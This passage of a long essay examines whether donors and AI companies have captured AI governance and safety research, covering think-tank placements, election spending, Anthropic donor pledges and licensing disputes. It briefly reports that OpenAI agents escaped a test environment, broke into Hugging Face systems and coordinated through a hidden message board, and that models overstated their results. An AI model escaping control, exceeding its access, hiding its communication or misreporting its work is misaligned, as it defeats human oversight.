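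The drafting is the best evidence of influence in the dispute because it puts people at a grantee organisation close to the wording of a government order, but it isn't evidence that the funder asked for that wording. RAND routinely advises the government, and it says its rules stop funders from influencing its conclusions. Biden's order on the *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* also went well beyond catastrophic risk. It promised workers a say through collective bargaining and warned against excessive workplace surveillance, which are both concerns of Open Philanthropy's critics.

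Cruz's letter should be read with some care. He was the committee's senior Republican, wrote it two months before an election, and presented the order as part of a plan to censor Americans. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The charge moves to the right

In 2023 the accusation that donors were buying influence came mainly from researchers who feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias and privacy. By November 2025 it came from the White House, in David Sacks's attack on the "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that Sacks cited Weiss-Blatt's research on donors and a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, saw more benefit than harm in AI. He took the gap as a sign that donors' money had turned Americans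 against the technology.

The poll can't support that conclusion, because China and the United States differ in far more than their philanthropy. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, answered that most people worried about cheating, bias and jobs rather than extinction, so if donors had tried to shape public opinion, they hadn't spread the fear they intended. His answer is weaker now, because by September 2026 a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. That doesn't prove Sacks right either, since by then AI companies' own leaders and staff were issuing warnings that could also have raised public concern.

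Jacob Coxon set off the next round of attacks when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and posted a thread warning of the dangers of AI, which went viral. Within weeks the Pentagon was promising "Americanism, not effective altruism" on social media. Nolan and Forlini report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to "strong arm" the military, and that his under secretary for research, Emil Michael, called its ideology "dangerous". The officials attacked the movement's beliefs and motives but said little about who had influenced which policy.

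In October, Wang tried to supply the missing links in a *Stanford Review* investigation. It starts with a July open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. Wang connects them to effective altruism through past jobs, funders, political donations and an account on the movement's forum.

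The help with the letter and the links to effective altruism are real, but Wang's inference that a premeditated campaign lay behind it is much weaker. He notes that one of Guidelight's leaders was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. But the fund closed in 2022, and that leader was a director from 2024 to 2025. Shared funders are also weak evidence of coordination, because one grantmaker supplies most of the field's philanthropic money. If seven in ten organisations take money from the same source, about half of all pairs will share that funder.

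There is better evidence that some people intended to gain influence. In a 2017 speech quoted by Fox News, Matheny urged effective altruists to take government jobs because even "fairly junior positions" could "wield incredible influence". He also recommended working for think tanks and government contractors. This was a public strategy, and Horizon fits it closely. The speech shows that the influence was sought deliberately, but not that it was improper, since other movements and industries also recruit people for government.

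### Lobbying and election money

Companies also pay for access, usually on a larger scale. In response to the Horizon story, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) pointed out that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, though that total covers every issue they lobby on, not only AI. In June 2026, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that an industry nonprofit had flown a dozen congressional aides to Austin, where they met executives and lobbyists from companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws.

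Donors spent much more money openly in the 2026 midterm elections. Most of it went through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums for or against candidates if they act independently of the campaigns. The largest on the industry side, Leading the Future, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

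Its main opponent was Public First, a network with one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts the company's total at $40 million by November.

The side that favours regulation spent more on candidates. Its super PACs had spent $44.4 million by 6 November and the industry's had spent $27.9 million, according to Gage. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) had reported a similar figure in October, $48 million from safety groups and individual donors combined. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a total of $250 million for cryptocurrency and AI, including $170 million from crypto. That leaves about $80 million for AI, reasonably close to Gage's total of $72.3 million.

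AI industry money went to both sides, with Anthropic funding groups that favour regulation and OpenAI's president funding their opponents. Gage lists the pro-regulation groups' funders as Anthropic and its staff, other technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, but does not mention Coefficient Giving. These groups are campaign organisations rather than research institutes, although some AI safety researchers gave them their own money. Some of the safety money was a response to industry money. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Axios that he started donating because he had seen what Leading the Future was doing.

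Candidate spending also understates the industry's reach. Leading the Future's network still had $34 million in cash in late October, and politicians may keep quiet about AI to avoid becoming its next target. The group had also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

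The election results are weak evidence of what the money achieved. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, two groups hostile to AI money, targeted candidates who all lost, but most of them were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. The two main networks had their biggest fight over Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. They spent $21.3 million on his candidacy in a New York primary, which he lost.

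### Who spread the backlash?

Some defenders of AI safety, accused of being part of a paid campaign, have made the same accusation against their critics. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine became sharply more common just after Coxon's resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz or industry-backed political groups.

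Johnston's outlet, Model Republic, is linked to the Midas Project, which campaigns against AI companies' conduct, so he isn't neutral. He does say that safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism, and that some heavy posters had no known industry ties. But his argument has the same weakness as Wang's, since a viral resignation would make many people post about the same thing in the same week without anybody organising them. Because he looked for accounts that were pushing the attacks, his data also can't show how much of the wider hostility came from the industry.

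Model Republic's later investigation, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026), has stronger evidence on payment. It identifies more than 80 influencers who were probably paid to promote articles, including some that attacked "AI doomers". One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a political nonprofit connected to Brockman and to Andreessen Horowitz's founders. For most of the other influencers, the investigation infers payment from similar posts.

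### Did anyone get the rule they paid for?

The salaries, placements, grants and RAND's help with the order are all documented, but it is much harder to show that any of this changed a particular rule.

Critics of Horizon point to export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act to put American buyers of top chips ahead of foreign ones. His office didn't reply when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The fellow may even have written all of it, but national security hawks wanted tighter controls for their own reasons, and Banks may have taken on the fellow because he already cared about the subject.

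The record of Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, is even harder to explain. He once said that cutting-edge AI had him "freaked out" and called for regulation. A year later, after a lobbying drive led by IBM and Meta, he was unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down on advanced models, according to a press report quoted in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. Then in July 2026 he introduced a bill requiring an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems. Wang notes that Anthropic is the second-largest contributor to Lieu's campaign. He also reports that the bill came two days after OpenAI disclosed that its experimental agents had broken out of a test environment, and that Lieu cited that incident as his reason. Lobbyists, donors and events could each explain part of his record, but the OpenAI incident is the simplest explanation for the bill's timing.

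The Biden order remains the most likely example of a grantee's work becoming policy, though Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Cruz had asked RAND to explain its part in detail and to name everyone who worked on it. Comparing RAND's drafts with the final text of Section 4 would show how much of the wording RAND supplied, though officials might have written something similar without RAND's help.

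## Does the field serve the companies it studies?

Frontier AI companies hire AI governance researchers, write papers with them, and decide which outsiders may examine their models. The companies' shareholders may soon be among the field's biggest donors. Critics fear capture, in which a body that should judge independently comes to favour those it oversees or depends on.

Companies can capture a field without bribing its researchers. A former congressional staffer quoted in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said that companies can support people whose sincere beliefs already suit them, "rather than paying them to change their view". The researchers stay honest, but those a company likes end up with more jobs, data, co-authors and money than the rest.

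### Jobs and personal ties

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. At Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, he had led the team that investigated the beliefs behind its priorities, such as how soon transformative AI might arrive. He thus helped form the funder's view of AI risk and now works for a company that many of its grantees study. He showed the post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it, though he wrote that he spoke only for himself.

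The closest tie is a marriage. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, is the husband of Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei and works at the company himself. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, he led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous models. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco that month, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Three of them were recruiters. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, which the article discloses.)

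A researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic next year has a reason to avoid criticizing it now. A researcher with friends there will hear the company's side of a dispute first, from people they trust. But former insiders know which safety measures a company could carry out, and a field without them would probably write worse rules.

People in the movement disagree about whether companies change the people they hire. In the comments under *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, a post on the effective altruism forum, one participant could think of few convincing cases of this happening. Most of the people this commenter knew who had moved from safety to building more capable models had been comfortable with that work from the start. Another replied that a thoughtful person corrupted by money would still give thoughtful-sounding reasons, so the lack of obvious cases is weak evidence. The answer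 may not matter much for the field as a whole, because if companies mostly hire people who are comfortable with them, and those people later advise governments, the pool of experts will lean towards the companies even if nobody changes their mind.

### The fight over licences

The best-known case of joint authorship is a July 2023 paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, *Frontier AI Regulation*. Eight of its 24 authors, including three of the six lead authors, listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or the research arm of Cohere, another AI developer. Another author worked on it while a contractor for OpenAI. Markus Anderljung worked at GovAI. The paper carries a notice that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim in it, or an employer's endorsement.

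The authors wanted governments to set safety standards for the most capable models, require companies to report on their development, and make sure they complied. One way to ensure compliance was to require a licence to release such a model widely, and perhaps even to train it, much as a drug company needs approval to sell a new medicine. To keep the licence, a company would have to assess the model for dangerous abilities, let outside experts test it, and watch for new problems after release. The authors thought licensing would be excessive for the AI systems of 2023 and justified only if later models could cause large-scale harm.

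Critics said that licences would protect the companies that already led the market, because much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for every company. If an application costs $20 million, it adds 2% to the cost of a $1 billion model but doubles the cost of a $20 million one. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says sincere campaigners can contribute to this by persuading lawmakers that a danger is real, after which industry lobbyists bend the resulting rules to suit their employers. It calls these campaigners "Baptists", after an economists' story about American bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers supported for profit.

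Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, worried more about power than profits. His essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argued that strict licensing and surveillance would concentrate power in unsustainable ways and might undo some of the social gains of the Enlightenment. The essay began as a critical review of the draft paper, whose authors thank him for his feedback.

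Much of their reply was already in the paper. They warned that regulation can increase the power of established companies and said governments should design the rules to counteract this. They suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply, powers to stop dominant companies from abusing their position, and public support for wide access to low-risk systems. They also suggested guarding against capture with a waiting period before officials could take industry jobs, staff rotation within the regulator, and detailed input from academics and civil society before any of this began. But Howard saw concentrated power as the central problem, and the paper deals with it in a few sentences near the end.

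One of the authors later told critics in an online discussion that the main aim had been to bring people from many organisations together behind regulation. The author acknowledged that having many co-authors often weakens recommendations on a contentious subject, but thought this was worth it. We can't tell from this whether the company authors were responsible for any weakening, since a coalition of academics and think tanks would also have had to compromise.

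The argument that licensing costs would have helped the companies whose staff signed the paper, by keeping out competitors, is weak for the largest models. Any company that can afford to train one can also afford the lawyers. An economist at a think tank told Wei and colleagues that barriers to entry are irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

A better argument concerns open models, which anyone can download. The paper recommends that developers keep the ability to withdraw a model quickly, for example by not releasing it openly until doing so seems safe enough. OpenAI can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but Meta, which released Llama 2 for download that same month, could not recall every copy. The proposal therefore suited OpenAI's way of doing business better than Meta's, whether or not any of the authors intended this.

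The industry's later actions don't fit the idea that it wanted licences. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, but by 2025 the company's president was funding a super PAC that fights AI regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors.

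Critics of the industry report something similar. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) maps how AI companies interfere with regulation and describes their influence as a threat to the rule of law. The companies' most common messages were that regulation stifles innovation and amounts to red tape, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. This paper and the work discussed above come from opposite sides of the debate about regulation, which makes it more likely that they are right about what companies usually ask for.

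Anderljung and his co-author Anton Korinek repeated the case for regulation in Lawfare in January 2024. They cited the turmoil on OpenAI's board as a sign that companies can't govern themselves, an argument that people trying to please OpenAI would be unlikely to make.

The accusation that safety protects incumbents has since reached the courts. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

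The economic logic is plausible. If the leading companies all slowed down together, none would lose ground to the others, and their customers would wait longer for better products. That could be true even if the slowdown made AI much safer. But similar public statements are not necessarily an agreement, and the suit is against companies, not research institutes.

### What companies ask for in Washington

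Wei and colleagues studied how companies influence American AI policy and what they hope to gain. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. None of the interviewees worked for a company developing general-purpose AI.

Under the study's definition, regulatory capture occurs only when industry influence causes a policy that goes against the public interest. Successful lobbying for a good law doesn't count. The public interest condition is hard to apply, because the interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to legal certainty.

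Most of them did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three suggested that companies might use regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted it. One reasoned that AI developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses and so weren't trying to protect them. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing to list their shares.

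| How companies exert influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Warning that rules would help China win an AI race |
| Direct advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence on academia | 10 | Paying for university research centres |
| Managing information | 9 | Publishing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
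| Status | 7 | Politicians who want to be seen with a famous chief executive |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and events |

Agenda-setting is the most relevant of these to the AI governance field. Several interviewees worried that voluntary company policies, including Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, were becoming the template for regulation. Researchers who improve such a policy may make it safer and also make lawmakers more likely to settle for it. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation is often useful.

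Academics who study AI's social effects have company ties too. One AI ethics researcher described standing with a small group at a leading conference on fairness in AI, all of them very critical of corporate influence. The researcher asked how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had. Interviewees thought think tanks could face the same pressures as universities.

The counts are only a rough guide to which methods matter most, because Wei and colleagues didn't choose their interviewees at random and showed them a list of methods before asking which ones companies were using. The study also covered only companies, not philanthropic funders. That gap is relevant because the lead author was a fellow at RAND, which has ties to both Open Philanthropy and Anthropic.

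### Needing the company's permission

Officials depend on AI companies partly because the companies know far more than anyone else. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this gap in knowledge, the speed of the technology and the concentration of resources in a few firms make AI regulation especially prone to capture. Lawmakers who realise how little they know ask the experts, many of whom work for the companies.

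Outside researchers also depend on companies for access. They can test a public chatbot on their own, but they need a company's cooperation to study its unreleased models or internal records. A researcher who publishes something damaging may worry that the company will choose someone else next time.

For example, in July 2026 some of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI brought in two outside nonprofits to investigate, Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI models. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reported that Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The three found that the agents had coordinated through a hidden message board.

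The grant in the headline came from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The Next Web treats this as a weakness in the arrangement, but it isn't obvious which way the money would bias the work. Coefficient's main donor has invested in Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, so a financial bias might have made Redwood harsher on OpenAI. OpenAI's power to choose its investigators seems more concerning. It picked two respected groups that published an embarrassing account, but nothing in the arrangement would have stopped it from picking friendlier ones.

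Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, defended philanthropy's role by saying that governments move slowly and that "you don't necessarily want [the companies] regulating themselves". He also said that the American and British AI safety institutes had struggled to keep their staff. If he is right, the only outside reviewers available for now may be those who depend on donors and company access.

### Anthropic's money

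Until recently, critics of company money mostly objected to corporate grants and Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic. Donations may soon be much larger, and they will come from the people who build the models.

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer used a Forbes estimate that each owns about 1.8% of the company, which investors valued at $380 billion in February 2026. That makes each pledge worth about $5.4 billion, and all seven together about $37.8 billion. Transformer called the total nearly ten times all that Coefficient had given away. The Next Web later put Coefficient's giving at $7 billion, which would make the pledges a little over five times as large. The pledges aren't legally binding, and the founders could take decades to fulfil them.

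Employees other than the founders also hold shares, and many have promised to donate. Berger's forecast of $40 billion a year in new giving includes money from these employees, the founders and the OpenAI Foundation. It depends on both companies completing their planned share listings. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who published the underlying model in May 2026, thought the annual figure could approach $100 billion if the companies doubled in value and the donors gave away nearly 14% of their charitable wealth a year instead of 10%.

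Much of this money would go to causes such as malaria prevention. But Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that leading companies ask independent bodies to review their safety claims, and requires these bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky has acknowledged that many Anthropic employees are part of the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A nonprofit that owns no Anthropic shares would satisfy the rule as written, even if most of its income came from people who own them.

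In March 2026, a writer on the effective altruism forum argued that this amounts to capture through philanthropy, and that nobody planned it:

1. Effective altruists decided that AI safety was one of the most important causes.
2. That drew some of them into AI companies.
3. A few of those companies became enormously valuable, which made their employees rich.
4. The employees give to the organisations that their movement recommends.
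5. Some of those organisations evaluate the companies that made the donors rich.
6. The movement is good at asking whether a charity is cost-effective, but may not notice if its donors' interests have changed what it counts as effective.

The last step is especially relevant to AI safety because people trying to prevent a catastrophe that hasn't happened can't measure their results the way a malaria charity can count deaths. They must rely on expert opinion about which work is useful, and many of the experts work for the companies or for groups that the same donors fund.

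The writer considers the step from many separate donations to capture the weakest in the argument, because communities usually fund what they believe in and there is nothing sinister about that. The writer answers that a group is captured once it can no longer risk publishing findings that threaten its donors, even if it has no such findings now. A drug company that pays for the institute testing its medicines creates this problem even when the medicines work.

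Under this definition, a group can be captured without changing a word of its research, so nothing it publishes can show that it isn't. It might be more useful to call this "dependence" and keep the word "capture" for cases where the dependence had some effect.

The argument also assumes that Anthropic's thousands of staff will favour similar groups, although some of them criticise the company. The writer expects them to agree often enough because they share colleagues, friends, advisers and a financial interest in Anthropic's success. Transformer similarly predicts that groups that test models or do technical safety research will probably do well, while campaigners such as PauseAI, who want development to stop, will probably get little. PauseAI's American director already accuses Coefficient of refusing to fund her group in order to protect Anthropic. She has an obvious stake, and a funder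 could also reject the group because it thinks a pause is unwise.

The share price probably matters less than these relationships. If a review lowered Anthropic's value by 5% and its employees cut their donations by 5%, a nonprofit that received $20 million a year from them would lose $1 million. It could lose all $20 million if the donors took the review personally.

Some people think the expected money is already changing behaviour. *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* says that many of the writer's acquaintances now spent more time trying to influence Anthropic staff than working out how to do good. The post likens the mood to the months before FTX collapsed, although it calls Anthropic a legitimate company and doesn't accuse it of fraud. This is one person's impression, from someone who was turning down well-paid jobs to start a charity. But it suggests a harm that donation totals will miss,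 because organisations can start to court donors before receiving anything.

### Will the predictions settle it?

The forum writer listed three things that should happen within five years if the worry is justified. Money from Anthropic shares would make up more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits. Groups that recommend binding limits on frontier AI would grow more slowly than the field as a whole. And METR's budget would grow more slowly than the budgets of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR found substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry.

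The 40% threshold is within reach. Manifund expects AI safety giving of about $1.85 billion in 2026. If other donors stayed at that level, Anthropic's founders and staff would have to add about $1.2 billion a year to supply 40% of the new total. If the founders alone paid out a tenth of their pledges each year, they would give nearly $3.8 billion annually at the February valuation. A third of that would be enough.

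The first prediction would be confirmed if more than 40% of the funding came from Anthropic shares, but that would show only that the money was concentrated, not that it had changed anyone's research. Coefficient already supplies more than half, so the field might depend less on its largest source than it does now. The writer would count it as evidence against the theory if more than half of the funding came from outside the industry and the field's findings led to binding limits on Anthropic. Both could happen with 42% of the money coming from Anthropic shares, so the same outcome could confirm the prediction and count against the theory.

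The METR test has a different flaw. METR's growth could slow because it refuses money from AI companies and their executives, even if no donor punishes it.

The prediction about binding limits is the most useful because it concerns what groups recommend. It would be more useful if researchers separated donors with Anthropic shares from other donors. If donors with shares consistently avoided groups that favour binding limits, while other foundations funded those groups at a normal rate, that would be good evidence that the donors' interests were shaping the field. If both sets of donors avoided these groups, the groups might just be less convincing.

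The forum writer also listed several forces that could prevent capture. Government budgets for AI safety are growing, foundations such as Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan have begun to fund AI work, and grantmakers may have conflict-of-interest rules that the writer didn't know about. Anthropic's staff could help by choosing their own grantees. If they give their money to Coefficient instead, the field will have richer donors but hardly any more independent judgement. Berger told Semafor, as quoted by The Next Web, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

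Some critics don't think this question needs testing. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and effective altruism (EA) a dangerous cult, and expects the IPO to send the movement billions. Amodei, whom many regard as an important early figure in the movement, now denies any link to it, according to eNCA. The label matters less than where Anthropic's staff send their money, which outsiders will be able to check at least in part.

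In November 2026, Williams also argued that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and is too open to handing the future to AI. The second complaint concerns the movement's values, so it would stand even if every donor sold their shares in AI companies. Neither complaint automatically applies to AI governance institutes, many of whose staff are not effective altruists.

### Research and rules that companies dislike

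The field often supports proposals that AI companies oppose, which is evidence against the claim that it serves them. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and then wrote that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. The field was therefore willing to fight most of the industry, but its position was closest to that of Anthropic, the company with which it has the most ties. The bill's history alone doesn't show whether Anthropic moved towards the field's view or the field was more willing to compromise with Anthropic.

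Groups also publish awkward findings about companies they have financial links to. Wei and colleagues used Anthropic's policy as an example of agenda-setting, despite RAND's connections to the company. Transformer took money from Coefficient and published a detailed account of Coefficient's ties to Anthropic. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies, but it reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) that an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model had failed to match a recent human research result and had overstated what they achieved.

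These examples rule out the crudest version of the charge, that money buys silence. They are weaker evidence against a subtler bias, because none of the findings, such as a disappointing test result or an article about employees' friendships, was likely to do a company much harm. Recommending that regulators block a company's next model would be a harder test of a grantee's independence.

Some of the field's most prominent allies want it to break with AI companies entirely. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded employees to quit. Karnofsky instead favours finding ways to make companies reduce risks without slowing them down. Both want AI to be safe, but they disagree about whether working with the companies achieves that. If Bengio is right, Anthropic benefits from the many safety researchers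 who choose to work there, even if all of them are sincere. Karnofsky's view implies that their departure would leave people who worry less about safety in charge of the most powerful models.

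## Has concern about catastrophe crowded out present harms?

Critics of AI companies often argue that talk of catastrophe benefits those companies by drawing attention away from the harm their products already do. Philosophers and AI researchers call this the distraction argument.

The charge that concern about catastrophe has crowded out present harms combines several claims that need different evidence. Stories about extinction might make the public worry less about biased software, which an experiment can test. They might take research money away from present harms, but to show this a critic has to work out how the donors would otherwise have spent it. Legislators might spend their time on hypothetical disasters, which should show in the laws they write. Or talk of runaway machines might hide the people and companies responsible for harm, which could be true even if present harms received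 plenty of money and attention.

### What the critics argue

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, make the most sweeping version of the argument. They criticize the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do more or less any intellectual task. They trace the goal of building AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven overlapping beliefs and communities, including transhumanism (the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves), effective altruism and longtermism.

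Much of Gebru and Torres's case doesn't depend on this history. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, they argue that nobody can design proper safety tests for a system with no defined purpose. An engineer can test a bridge against the heaviest load it should carry, but there is no equivalent test for a machine that is supposed to do everything. They add that the race to build AGI uses enormous resources, and that the environmental damage and unsafe outputs fall hardest on marginalised groups. Yet a company building AGI can call itself an "AI safety" organisation because it says it is protecting humanity from a dangerous version of AGI. Gebru and Torres would rather see researchers build well-defined systems for limited uses.

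Brennan replies in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the acronym lumps together people who disagree. (The essay appeared in Asterisk, a magazine with roots in effective altruism.) The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause because he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cost lives. Brennan grants that the two share assumptions outsiders may miss, such as that AI will largely determine humanity's future. But plenty of people fear AI without wanting to enhance humans or settle space. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), which examines the assumptions behind talk of AGI, also warns that sceptics may treat their target as more uniform than it is. These are good objections to grouping the ideologies as one family, but they don't address the point about testing.

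Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, observed in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most capable models. Lazar and Nelson thought the technical research then setting the agenda could not answer some critical questions, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit both current and future dangers.

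In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar describes a sociotechnical approach as one that treats an AI system as part of a larger social system. A hiring model might pass every technical test and still do harm because managers trust it too much, or because rejected applicants have nobody to appeal to. This is a criticism of how people study AI's dangers, and someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously could accept all of it.

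*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated systems. AlgorithmWatch works mainly on present harms, so it has a stake in where attention goes. It says that long-term risks matter but objects to how longtermists reason about them. It argues that they treat AGI as inevitable, which shifts the debate from whether to build it to how to align it, and that they attach numbers to guesses. It also argues that their priorities look neutral because everyone opposes extinction, but that their calculations leave little room for moral ideas that are hard to quantify, such as human rights.

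Suppose a research programme cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million, and humanity's future could contain 10 trillion people. The programme would save an expected 10 million lives, a benefit that no law against biased hiring software could match. Loi and colleagues conclude that concern for the present and concern for the future aren't inherently incompatible, but that comparing expected lives saved in this way will always favour the future.

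But counting only people alive today can give the same result, since a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion means 800 million expected deaths. So the dispute is mainly about whether 10% is a reasonable estimate. AlgorithmWatch has a good point, since such figures come from asking experts about something unprecedented rather than from counting past cases. But that uncertainty means the real risk could be higher than the experts think as well as lower.

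### Do frightening stories make people care less?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public attention with three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

Participants in the three main groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much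 they would matter if they happened.

The existential headlines led people to rate AI about a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, for its ability to cause a catastrophe. The table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted P-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if this value is below 0.05.

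| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the stories distracted people, these numbers should be negative. Only one is, and it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. That result did not recur in the larger third experiment. In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm.

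This is decent evidence that a few alarming articles don't make people care less about bias or job losses. Years of coverage might have a different effect, and the experiments took place before public worry about AI surged in 2026. Participants could also give both kinds of risk a high score, whereas an editor with one front page, or a committee chair with one hearing left before the summer, has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise notes that the experiments don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

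### Have the two kinds of research competed?

Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap!*, measured how far apart AI safety and AI ethics researchers are. They presented it at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They used keyword lists and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then classified each selected paper by which list its keywords came from.

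| Keywords in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
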